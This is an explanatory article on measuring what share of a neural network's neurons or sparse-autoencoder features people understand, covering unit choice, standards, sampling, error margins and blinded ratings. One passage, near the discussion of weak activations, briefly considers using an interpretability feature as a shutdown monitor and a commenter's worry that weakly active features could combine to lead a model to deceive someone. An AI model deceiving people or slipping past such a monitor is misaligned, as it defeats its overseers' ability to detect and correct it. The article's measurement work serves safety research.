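# Measuring how much of a neural network humans can understand

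## What a percentage of understanding is a percentage of

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program that runs chatbots and image recognisers. Programmers train a network on data instead of writing its rules themselves, and training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does its task well. Researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, since each part does simple arithmetic, but Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that they do not know why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see. They often report their progress as the percentage of a network's parts that people can understand.

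These percentages differ widely. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of the neuron poles in one language model have a single main job, where a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center responded that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

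The two numbers differ by a factor of at least nine thousand, but both could be right. Cammarata counted poles and asked whether each had one main job. Hilton was talking about everything that happens inside a model. Anyone who reports such a percentage has made five choices, stated or not: which parts to count, what total to divide by, what it takes for a part to count as understood, who judges that, and which parts and inputs the judge looks at.

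### Neurons, features and explanations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The hidden layers lie between input and output, and each computes new numbers from those of the layer before. A neuron is one number computed in a hidden layer, and its value on a given token is its activation. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" only for units in the middle of an MLP (multilayer perceptron), the block in each layer that processes every token separately. A percentage calculated over MLP neurons leaves out the model's attention blocks, which carry information from one token to another.

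A neuron's input side is the set of texts that make it active. On its output side, the neuron multiplies one fixed vector (a list of numbers) by its activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers use, as *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes. An explanation is a short description of either what makes the neuron active or what it does to the output.

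Many neurons are hard to describe briefly because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts if each neuron stood for one, as the lay account in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* points out. Combinations allow more, and they seldom interfere with one another as long as most concepts are absent from most inputs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) treats polysemantic neurons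 as a logical consequence of superposition, though it also reports neurons with a single clear meaning.

Bricken and colleagues use a small calculation to show that a neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition. Their example is a network with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of input, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own correct token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its average loss, the penalty for giving the right token a low probability, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training pushes towards the lower loss, so the neuron ends up with two meanings even though nothing else competes for it. A mixed neuron may therefore be the grouping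 that gave the lowest loss in training.

Researchers who wanted cleaner parts turned to features. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that they treat as one unit, and the common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large list. In symbols, if x is the vector of activations on one token,

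x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a feature's direction, and each f(x) is how active that feature is on the token. Training rewards the SAE for a close match to x and penalises it for using much feature activity, so that most of the f values are zero on any one token.

Researchers still disagree about which unit is right. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) objects that an SAE learns to reconstruct activations rather than capture the model's computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which removes one reason to prefer features.

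### The unit and the total

Even a single neuron is a less definite unit than it sounds. Many recent language models compute a neuron's activation by multiplying two numbers, and Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, point out that each can be positive or negative, giving four sign combinations. They examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model. Its weights suggested a connection with the word "again". When both numbers were positive, they saw no pattern, and the strongest activation fell on "door" and the next on the ending of "volcanoes". A second combination tended to come just before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead", and a third showed nothing obvious. The examples fit "again" only when both numbers were negative, as with "once" in "once again".

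Two of the four combinations made sense. Someone who counts whole neurons has to record this mixed result as either a pass or a fail. Counting each pole separately does not fully solve this problem, because the readable "again" cases and the unreadable "door" cases share the positive pole, since two negatives multiply to a positive. The "again" activations are also much smaller, so a list of the strongest positive examples would miss them.

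When the percentage is of features, the researcher chooses the total. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the same layer of 512 neurons with totals from 512 to 131,072 features, a 256-fold increase. Features split as the total grew. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did. One preferred letters and another preferred digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode readable text. With 16,384, there were many more base64 features.

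Knowing that this layer recognises base64 counts as understanding 1 feature in 512 (0.20%) in the small SAE and 3 in 4,096 (0.07%) in the larger one, or 2 in 4,096 if the rater gave up on the puzzling one. Splitting can also inflate a percentage. One of the larger SAEs had over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, and a rater who finds them easy gets a hundred passes for what is arguably one insight. Bricken and colleagues take splitting as a sign that the correct number of features matters less than it might seem, since a small SAE gives a kind of summary of a large one. That seems fair for exploring a network, but it doesn't help much with a percentage, because the number of features is the denominator.

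A single neuron can also be divided into subunits, using a method described in *DUNE* (2026). The method divided three neurons of a small Gemma model into 24, 19 and 24 subunits, which raised the total from 3 units to 67. The subunits that the study evaluated had narrower patterns than the original neurons, such as sports scores or cell biology. But the study evaluated only 18 subunits, so a percentage based on them would describe about a quarter of the new total.

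The total can also shrink. During SAE training, some features stop activating, even across a very large number of inputs. Bricken and colleagues reset these dead features so that they could learn something else, and in one comparison of SAEs of different sizes they left out features that were active extremely rarely. Both steps make sense for studying features, but removing units that nobody could explain raises the percentage understood without anyone understanding more. Keeping them has a drawback too, since a unit that never activates has no effect to explain, at least on the inputs tried.

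An invented audit gives an idea of how far such choices can move a result. A network has 320,000 neurons, and an auditor samples 400 of them. Suppose that both poles make sense in 240 neurons, one pole makes sense in another 100, and neither does in the remaining 60, of which 20 were never active on any text the auditor ran. If a neuron counts as understood only when both poles make sense, the understood share is 240 of 400, or 60%. If one readable pole is enough, it is 340 of 400, or 85%. Counting poles instead of neurons gives 580 of 800, or 72.5%. Leaving out the 20 silent neurons lifts the three figures to 63%, 89% and 76%. The judgements behind all six numbers are identical. (Weighting each unit by its effect on the output would make silent units irrelevant, but it answers a different question.)

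### What counts as understood

The weakest standard requires only that a person can form a hypothesis about a unit by looking at its top-activating examples, the inputs on which it is most active. This test is quick, but its result depends heavily on what the person is willing to see as one thing. For years the stock example of a polysemantic neuron was one in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now contends that it responds to a V shape common to both, as *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* recounts. If that is right, the neuron now counts as understood, even though the neuron itself hasn't changed. Tigges and colleagues note more generally that calling a neuron polysemantic can depend on what one takes a single concept to be. For example, two closely related idioms in two languages,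 a case Cammarata mentions, could count as one concept or two.

A description is more trustworthy if it predicts when the unit is active on text that nobody used to write the description. The prediction fails if the unit is active where the description does not apply or inactive where it does. Bricken and colleagues checked for both failures in a feature that they describe as responding to Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5. However, the feature was inactive on some Arabic text, including the common prefix "al-", where a different feature was active.

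Whether "responds to Arabic script" is a good description therefore depends on how far down into the weak activations one looks. Cammarata names this as a large factor in the 90% estimate. One neuron in the essay responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines, so "the Titanic" describes its strong activations accurately but its whole range poorly. Tigges and colleagues defend focusing on strong activations because they found that neurons exert most of their downstream influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their range of values. That is a reason to care more about strong activations, but it doesn't explain the weak ones.

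A standard based on prediction also needs a pass mark. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a 2023 project in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for the neurons of a smaller model, GPT-2. The explanations for more than 1,000 neurons correlated with the neurons' real behaviour at 0.8 or higher, but those for the vast majority failed. Bricken and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.74 between their Arabic feature and an automatic score for Arabic script, and called it substantial. The two procedures differ, so the comparison is loose, but one of the clearest features in Bricken and colleagues' study would have missed a pass mark of 0.8.

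A neuron can have a high automated interpretability score and still have more than one meaning. Of the three neurons that DUNE split, the one with the highest score, 0.93, responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

A stricter standard requires the description to also predict how the unit affects the model's next token. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens. They also fixed the feature at its highest observed value to check that the text the model then wrote fitted the description. These experiments are informative because the SAE had learned only from activations, without information about their effects, so its training did not guarantee that a feature's effects would match the text that activates it.

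A neuron's output can be easier to understand than the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name "John" in two unrelated settings, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John. The neuron looks like a mixture when judged by its inputs, even though its output is simple. In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A study that looks only at outputs can therefore report a higher percentage understood than one that looks only at inputs. Only requiring both is reliably stricter than using one alone.

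Under the strongest standard, researchers must explain the unit's part in the whole computation: which earlier units drive it, which later ones use it, and what would go wrong without it. Researchers call such a chain of interacting units a circuit. Tigges and colleagues trace circuits to find out what roles a neuron plays in different contexts. The community study listed earlier tests groups of neurons. A group is necessary if the model's predictions change substantially when the researchers switch it off, and sufficient if the predictions mostly survive when they keep it and switch off the other MLP neurons in the same layers. One group of six neurons handles the article "an". Removing it shifted the predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, with 0 meaning identical. Keeping those six neurons, plus four that are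 always on, and removing the rest of the MLP computation in six layers shifted the predictions by only 0.053. This is strong evidence about one small behaviour, but it doesn't show what the same six neurons do in other text.

The table applies the four standards to ten neurons from the invented audit.

| Standard | Neurons that meet it | Understood share |
|---|---|---|
| A person can form a hypothesis from the top-activating examples | 1 to 9 | 90% |
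| The description also predicts activation on new text | 1 to 6 | 60% |
| The description also predicts the effect on the output | 1 to 4 | 40% |
| Researchers also know the neuron's part in the whole computation | 1 | 10% |

Neuron 10 looks like noise to everyone. Neurons 7, 8 and 9 looked clear in their strongest examples, but their descriptions failed on ordinary text. Neurons 5 and 6 are predictable, but switching them off changes the output in ways their descriptions don't predict. Suppose neuron 7 is like the "John" neuron and always adds the same word, although nobody can say exactly when. An auditor who asked only about effects would then pass neurons 1 to 4 and 7, or 50%, which is not a figure in the table.

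### The judge and the sample

Whether a person or a tool applies the standard, the result depends as much on what the judge can see as on how careful the judge is. Cammarata's Titanic neuron at first appeared to have some unrelated functions. A closer look showed that it was often active just before the word "boat". The analysis tool had missed this because it examined only the text before each activation. A person shown the same excerpts would probably have made the same mistake.

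*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a language model built primarily for Tamil, compared 120 neurons from each of four models, 40 from each third of the layers. The sample included only active neurons, so silent ones didn't count towards the total. For each neuron, AI agents saw the 12 contexts with the strongest activations and the six with the most negative ones, without knowing which model it came from. The agent gave a single verdict on the neuron, which passed if the agent judged it to have one clear function. As a check on their judgement, the agents also received fabricated neurons with no function to find.

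The same report also classifies neurons by language, using a rule that requires no judgement. A neuron belongs to a language if at least 16 of the 20 tokens that activate it most come from passages in that language. Any two people who apply this rule to the same texts will get the same answer, but the rule identifies only the language and nothing more about what the neuron does.

The texts are also a sample. In a collection of English recipes, a neuron that responds to Tamil news will look silent or show only its weak and confusing activations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the two Goodfire publications, argues that the distribution of prompts deserves more attention, because people took up interpretability partly to explain and predict behaviour in situations nobody had planned for.

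The choices in the invented audit are generous. The auditor counts whole neurons, keeps the silent ones in the total, and accepts a neuron if a rater can form a hypothesis about at least one of its poles from the top-activating examples. Two raters judge the units without knowing where each came from. The first result is the 85% above, or 340 of 400. Applied to the whole network, that would mean about 272,000 understood neurons out of 320,000, if the 400 resemble the 319,600 that nobody examined.

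## Drawing a sample that does not favour the easy cases

An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about 320,000 neurons has to sample neurons, activation levels and texts. Activation levels need sampling because a neuron may be active on millions of tokens and a rater can read only a few dozen excerpts. Texts need sampling because a neuron's activity depends on the network's input. Any of these samples can favour easy cases, and choosing neurons at random does not correct bias in the other two.

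### Which units

Researchers usually introduce a new method with units that are easy to interpret. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial language models, and began with four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They picked these because they were straightforward to interpret, and warned that the four did not represent the rest. They then compared features with neurons using random samples, with 50 of each inspected by eye and 100 of each given an automated test. Only these random samples could be used to estimate what percentage of features or neurons are interpretable.

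The same team studied only the middle layer of the model, partly because they expected to find interesting, abstract features there. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives some support for that expectation. It reports that the Pythia language models have neurons that track the context of a whole passage, such as French text or Go code, mostly in the middle layers. But the first quarter of the MLP layers seemed to rely on superposition much more than the rest, so an audit of the middle alone would miss the hardest part of these models. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in the course notes *Automated Interpretability*, report the opposite trend in GPT-2, where the scores of GPT-4's explanations fell with depth. Both results may be right, since the models and measures differ, but an auditor can't tell in advance which layers are hardest and should sample all of them.

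Filtering out units that are seldom active can also remove hard cases. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features in their smallest SAE were dead, compared with 35% in the next and 65% in the largest, which had about 34 million features. Even if people understood every live feature in the largest SAE, they would understand only 35% of its features. Some dead features may still be useful, since a feature for something that comes up once in 100 million tokens would usually be counted as dead.

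A list of features also leaves out some of the information stored in the model. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Among the chemical elements, cities, animals and foods they checked, rarer ones were more likely to lack a feature. Even a random sample from such a list therefore favours common concepts. Neurons don't have this problem, because the network's design determines which neurons are on the list.

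An auditor can prevent most of these biases by listing every unit in the network, letting a random number generator pick the sample, and publishing the picks before anyone looks at any unit. Publishing first matters because an auditor might otherwise redraw the sample to get a higher result. If the true understood share is 72.5%, and an auditor draws three samples of 400 and reports only the highest result, the reported figure will be about 1.9 percentage points too high on average, even though each draw is fair. Swapping a silent or confusing neuron for another also pushes the figure up, so such a neuron should stay in the sample and count as not understood.

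Dividing the network into strata, groups that the auditor samples separately, also helps. In the invented audit, the network has 40 layers of 8,000 neurons each, and the auditor draws ten at random from every layer. Each neuron still has a 1 in 800 chance of selection, but every layer is certain to be sampled. If the auditor took 20 neurons from a layer of special interest, each verdict from that layer would have to count half as much in the total.

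### Which activation levels

Top-activating examples are popular because they are efficient. Most neurons are rarely active, so a handful of random texts may not activate a given neuron. Atkinson and Feucht note that in the GPT-2 project, GPT-4 wrote better explanations from strongly activating texts than from random ones.

But a description written from a neuron's strongest examples may fit only those. This applies even to the roughly 0.3% of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that those explanations account for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour, but they may not account for its weaker activations. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that most human studies have had the same limitation.

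Templeton and colleagues did look at weaker activations. They took roughly 1,000 activations of each of their four showcase features and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text fitted the feature's description. The fit was very good for strong activations and got worse as activation fell. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence, or a feature may respond weakly to related ideas. The SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, or the description may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations.

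*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical reading of the study, draws a harsher conclusion from the same graph. Claude 3 Opus rated the median text that activated the bridge feature as irrelevant to the bridge. The critic estimated by eye that the feature's name fitted only the strongest activations, fewer than 10% of the total. These four features were chosen for their clarity, so a random feature would probably do worse.

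The critic also objects that the study took its displayed examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation strength. In a hypothetical feature, activations run from 0 to 10 and 90% of them are below 2. If a researcher divides that range into five equal intervals and shows the same number of examples from each, four-fifths of the examples will come from the strongest 10% of cases. If the researcher instead makes ten groups with equal numbers of cases, nine of the groups will contain only activations below 2. Cammarata also raises the choice between using percentiles and using fractions of the maximum, and is wary of imposing one standard on all neurons. That is reasonable when studying a single neuron closely, but an auditor needs to choose the rule in advance. Otherwise, each neuron may be shown over whichever range makes it look easiest to understand.

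Strong activations may deserve most of the attention, and the case for this is serious. Templeton and colleagues argue that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour, and Tigges and colleagues found that removing a language model's weakest neuron activations raised its loss only slightly. Templeton and colleagues also observed that setting weak feature activations to zero could make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. On this view, a rater who fails a unit because of its weak activations is relying on activations that have little effect on the network's behaviour.

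One commenter on the critical reading proposed weighting each activation by its strength as a compromise. Suppose a bridge feature is active on 100 tokens. Ten are about the bridge and have an activation of 10 each, while the other 90 are about something else and have an activation of 0.5 each. If every activation counts equally, 10% of them fit the description. Weighting by strength raises the share to 69%, because the ten bridge tokens account for 100 of the total activation of 145.

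Which figure is more useful depends on how someone wants to use the description. Templeton and colleagues steered the model by fixing the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, for which the weak range hardly matters. The critic instead imagines an operator who wants to shut a model down whenever its "code error" feature is active. A low threshold would cause many false alarms, and a high one would miss real errors. The commenter who proposed the weighting adds that weak activations could still matter in combination, if several slightly active features together lead a model to deceive someone. But the commenter also cites evidence against this worry. When Templeton and colleagues forced the code-error feature to a strongly negative value, the model predicted the output of buggy code as though the bug weren't there, which suggests that much of the model's handling of the bug depended on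 that one feature.

An auditor can draw a good sample without settling this dispute. The auditor can show raters the strongest excerpts and a random selection from the rest of the range, then report how well the description did on each. OpenAI's published GPT-2 data allows this because it includes top-activating texts, random samples from several bands of activation and completely random texts for each neuron. The completely random texts show where a neuron is inactive, which raters need to know to reject a description that is too broad. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) offers guidelines for writing explanations that hold over a wider set of activating contexts, not just the strongest.

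### Which texts

The best-known warning about texts is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021). BERT is an older language model that can summarise a sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random selection from Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most.

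Neuron 221's top sentences had a different theme in each of three text collections. Among the Quora questions, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they described events on particular dates, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who had used only one collection would have found the neuron easy to interpret and written a clear and confident description that failed on the other two.

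To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators judge each set of ten sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were top-activating or random. Some of the top-activating sets came from neurons and others from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of the 768 numbers.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
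|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were mostly real, since the annotators agreed on far fewer in random sentences. But they did not carry over from one collection to another, and the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

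Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's summaries. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, distinct enough that a simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy. A neuron's top sentences are therefore the ones at the edge of the region for whichever collection the researcher uses. Similar sentences also lie close together, so almost any edge will seem to have a theme, which explains why random directions did as well as neurons. Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places, although the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them.

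Some meaning did carry over between collections. The researchers sorted sentences into five equal groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far more than chance would produce across all four. A neuron can thus be consistently related to a few words even when its top examples suggest something else.

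Shone and Dunlap write that researchers turned away from neurons partly because explanations changed with the dataset. The BERT result is weaker evidence about MLP neurons than that history might suggest, because Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the numbers in a layer's final output. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* explains that there is little reason to expect each number in the running total between layers to have its own meaning, but that the arithmetic inside an MLP makes this more likely for its neurons.

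Top examples can mislead for MLP neurons too. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a neuron in an early layer of a small Pythia model that responds to "prime factors" and to many unrelated phrases. Someone who looked only at its top 20 examples would miss most of these phrases. The top examples also depend on how much text the researcher runs through the model. The original analysis used 300 million tokens. On 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe", which would make the neuron look like one for beauty ("Schönheit").

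In the November 2026 reply to Goodfire mentioned earlier, testingthewaters asks what the company's collection of prompts and documents contained, and lists kinds of text on which to try the methods:

- gibberish, and the odd tokens or sequences that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards
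- puzzles whose rules the model has to work out from the prompt itself

The post also suggests testing an explanation by checking whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. The post argues that evidence is missing but reports no experiment, and neurons might turn out to be just as clear on gibberish as on ordinary text. But nobody can know that from ordinary text alone, and safety researchers have particular reason to care about jailbreaks.

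The network can also narrow the range of text that reaches a neuron. Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of the many expert blocks in a layer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that neurons in these experts look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, sorting the tokens into groups with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model Goodfire studied, where the router's choice depends much less on what the token is, so the result may not carry over.

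In practice, the auditor can use a collection that deliberately includes code, less common languages, conversations, jailbreaks and gibberish, and report a separate result for each. Random texts from such a collection will still miss rare triggers. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. It separated titles from randomly chosen other tokens almost perfectly, yet titles made up less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings. The test missed this because random tokens from a large collection almost never include a section heading. The auditor also has to look where a description predicts that the neuron will be inactive, for example by searching English text for activations of a supposed French neuron.

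### The estimate and its margin of error

In the invented audit, 340 of the 400 neurons made sense on their top-activating examples. The auditor now uses a mixed collection of texts and shows the raters, for each pole, the ten strongest excerpts and ten random ones from the rest of its range. Fifty of the 340 neurons no longer make sense at either pole, and none of the other 60 becomes clearer. That leaves 290 of 400, or 72.5%. (The share of readable poles in the previous section was also 72.5%, which is a coincidence.)

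A different random draw would have given a slightly different result. The usual formula for the margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share in the sample, n is the number of units in it, and 1.96 is the multiplier that gives 95% confidence. Here it comes to 1.96 × √(0.725 × 0.275 / 400), or 0.044. The understood share is therefore 72.5% plus or minus 4.4 percentage points, a range of 68.1% to 76.9%, or about 218,000 to 246,000 neurons in the whole network. If the auditor repeated the draw many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the figure that the same raters would reach by judging all 320,000 neurons on the same texts. (Drawing ten neurons from each layer usually makes the true margin a little smaller than the formula gives.)

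The margin of error depends on the size of the sample, and hardly at all on the size of the network as long as the sample is a small part of it. Halving the margin to 2.2 points would take 1,600 neurons. With 100 units, as in Templeton and colleagues' automated test, the margin at the same share would be 8.8 points. A sample of that size can show a large difference between features and neurons, but it can't distinguish 70% from 75%.

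The formula assumes that chance in the draw is the only source of error. The earlier figure of 85%, from top-activating examples alone, has a margin of 3.5 points, so its range of 81.5% to 88.5% excludes 72.5%. The method that gives the higher figure also appears more precise, because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1. Examining more neurons wouldn't help, because if raters judged all 320,000 on their top-activating examples, there would be no sampling error and the answer would still be about 85%.

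Choosing layers for convenience has the same effect. Suppose raters understood 50 of the 100 neurons from the first ten layers and 240 of the 300 from the others. An auditor who skipped the first ten layers would report 80% plus or minus 4.5 points for the network, and the calculation would not show that a quarter of the network was missing.

The margin also leaves out error that comes from the texts. All 400 verdicts depend on the same collection, so a gap in it can bias many of them in the same direction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that a finite sample of inputs is only one source of uncertainty about an explanation, and that researchers should test their findings against explicit alternatives. The raters can also make mistakes. If 40 of the 290 neurons they passed should have failed, the result would be ten points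 too high, but the margin would still be 4.4 points.

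## Having people rate units without knowing where they came from

A rater who helped invent a method, or hopes it works, can easily rate its units too generously. In a blinded study, the organiser hides where each unit came from, so a rater who prefers one source can't knowingly favour it. Researchers have mostly used blinded ratings to compare two sources, such as neurons and SAE features, but an auditor can use the same procedure to estimate how much of a single network humans understand.

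### The procedure

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, set out a detailed protocol. They worked at Anthropic and had altered the design of a language model to make its neurons easier to understand. The alteration, which they called SoLU, had an obvious risk of bias, since the people judging the neurons had designed the model. They ran the study as follows:

1. They drew 60 random neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model of the same size, and mixed the two sets in random order.
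2. For each neuron, the rater saw about 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, in which the neuron was strongly active. Shades of red showed how active it was on each token.
3. The rater spent one to two minutes looking for a common theme.
4. The rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The instructions gave the word "apple" and any phrase relating to music as examples. Otherwise, the rater marked it as not interpretable.
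5. After the rating, the researchers revealed the sources and calculated the share of interpretable neurons in each model.

They did this for models of five sizes, from one to 64 layers, and added 60 neurons from another model, for a total of 660. Three of the paper's authors rated the neurons.

In the four smaller sizes, about 35% of the ordinary models' neurons passed, compared with about 60% of the SoLU models' neurons. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons in each group, the margin of error for each difference is about 17 percentage points. The 25-point gap recurs at four sizes, so it is very unlikely to be chance, but the nine-point gap in the largest model could be.

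The three raters did not have the same standards. Two of them passed about 40% of the ordinary neurons and the third passed about 20%, although all three passed about 60% of the SoLU neurons. When they talked it over after the unblinding, they concluded that the third rater had set a higher bar and been less willing to ignore small activations. Blinding had ensured that each rater applied the same standard to both models, as far as possible, but it could not make the raters agree on a standard. The understood share of an ordinary model was 20% or 40% depending on who was looking. (Cohen's kappa, which a later section covers, measures this kind of disagreement.)

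### Scoring the whole range of activation

Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning in its strongest activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt this. They doubted it most for models designed to have clear strong activations, as SoLU models were.

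In 2023, Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, changed the display and the rating scale. They divided each unit's activations into 11 equal intervals between zero and the maximum, and scored intervals separately against the description that the whole range suggested. One blinded rater, Adam Jermyn, scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The table shows the parts of the rubric and scores for two invented features.

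| Part of the rubric | Possible score | Invented feature A: "English text" | Invented feature B: "recipes for bread" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater's confidence in the description | 0–3 | 3 | 2 |
| How well the highlighted tokens fit it | 0–5 | 5 | 3 |
| How well the output tokens that the unit promotes fit it | 0–3 | 3 | 1 |
| If some of those don't fit, whether a gap in strength separates them from those that do | 0–1 | 0 | 0 |
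| How specific the description is | 0–3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 0–14 | 11 | 8 |

(The maximum is 14 and not 15 because the fourth part applies only when the third falls short of full marks.)

The median neuron scored 0, which means that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12. The neuron result is compatible with the SoLU study, in which 35% of neurons in ordinary models passed, because up to half of the neurons Jermyn rated could have scored much higher than 0. The models also differed, and Jermyn saw weak activations that the SoLU raters did not.

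Neither median is the share of units that people understand. To calculate that share from scores like these, someone has to choose a pass mark. Bricken and colleagues suggested, "very subjectively", that features scoring above 8 were quite interpretable. By that rule, invented feature A passes even though its description is so broad that it is nearly useless, because high scores on the other parts make up for a 0 on specificity. Invented feature B narrowly fails despite having a more informative description. An auditor can avoid this by requiring a minimum score on each part.

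The 2023 scores also leave out 460 of the SAE's 4,096 features, of which 168 were dead and 292 were very rare. Bricken and colleagues found almost none of the very rare ones interpretable. If all 460 were counted as uninterpretable, full marks for every other feature would give a score of 89%.

Reporting an average score creates a similar problem. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated units from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random features averaged 52.8. The average for features could mean that most are half clear, or that about half are very clear and the rest are not clear at all, and the understood share would be very different in the two cases. Features that the researchers had found to be part of a circuit averaged higher, at 62.3 for one task and 81.5 for another, which is a further reason not to treat the units in a published circuit as typical.

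### Comparing one dictionary with another

Once most researchers accepted that SAE features were easier to read than neurons, they began using blinded ratings to compare different kinds of SAE. These comparisons are harder because the differences are smaller.

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind tested Gated sparse autoencoders, which separate deciding whether a feature is active from estimating how active it is. Five people rated 150 features from Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B. They saw the features in random order, wrote an explanation where they could find one, and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the feature was interpretable. The researchers scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0, then paired each person's ratings of Gated and ordinary features from the same model, layer and part of the layer.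 Pairing helps because a strict rater lowers both scores in a pair and leaves the difference about the same.

Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A difference of 0.13 would result if the Gated feature were rated one step higher in a net 13 of every 100 pairs. The researchers concluded that Gated features were at least comparable, but could not say for certain whether Gated features were better. This seems right to us on these numbers, since a study of this size can't establish a small advantage, though it can rule out a large disadvantage.

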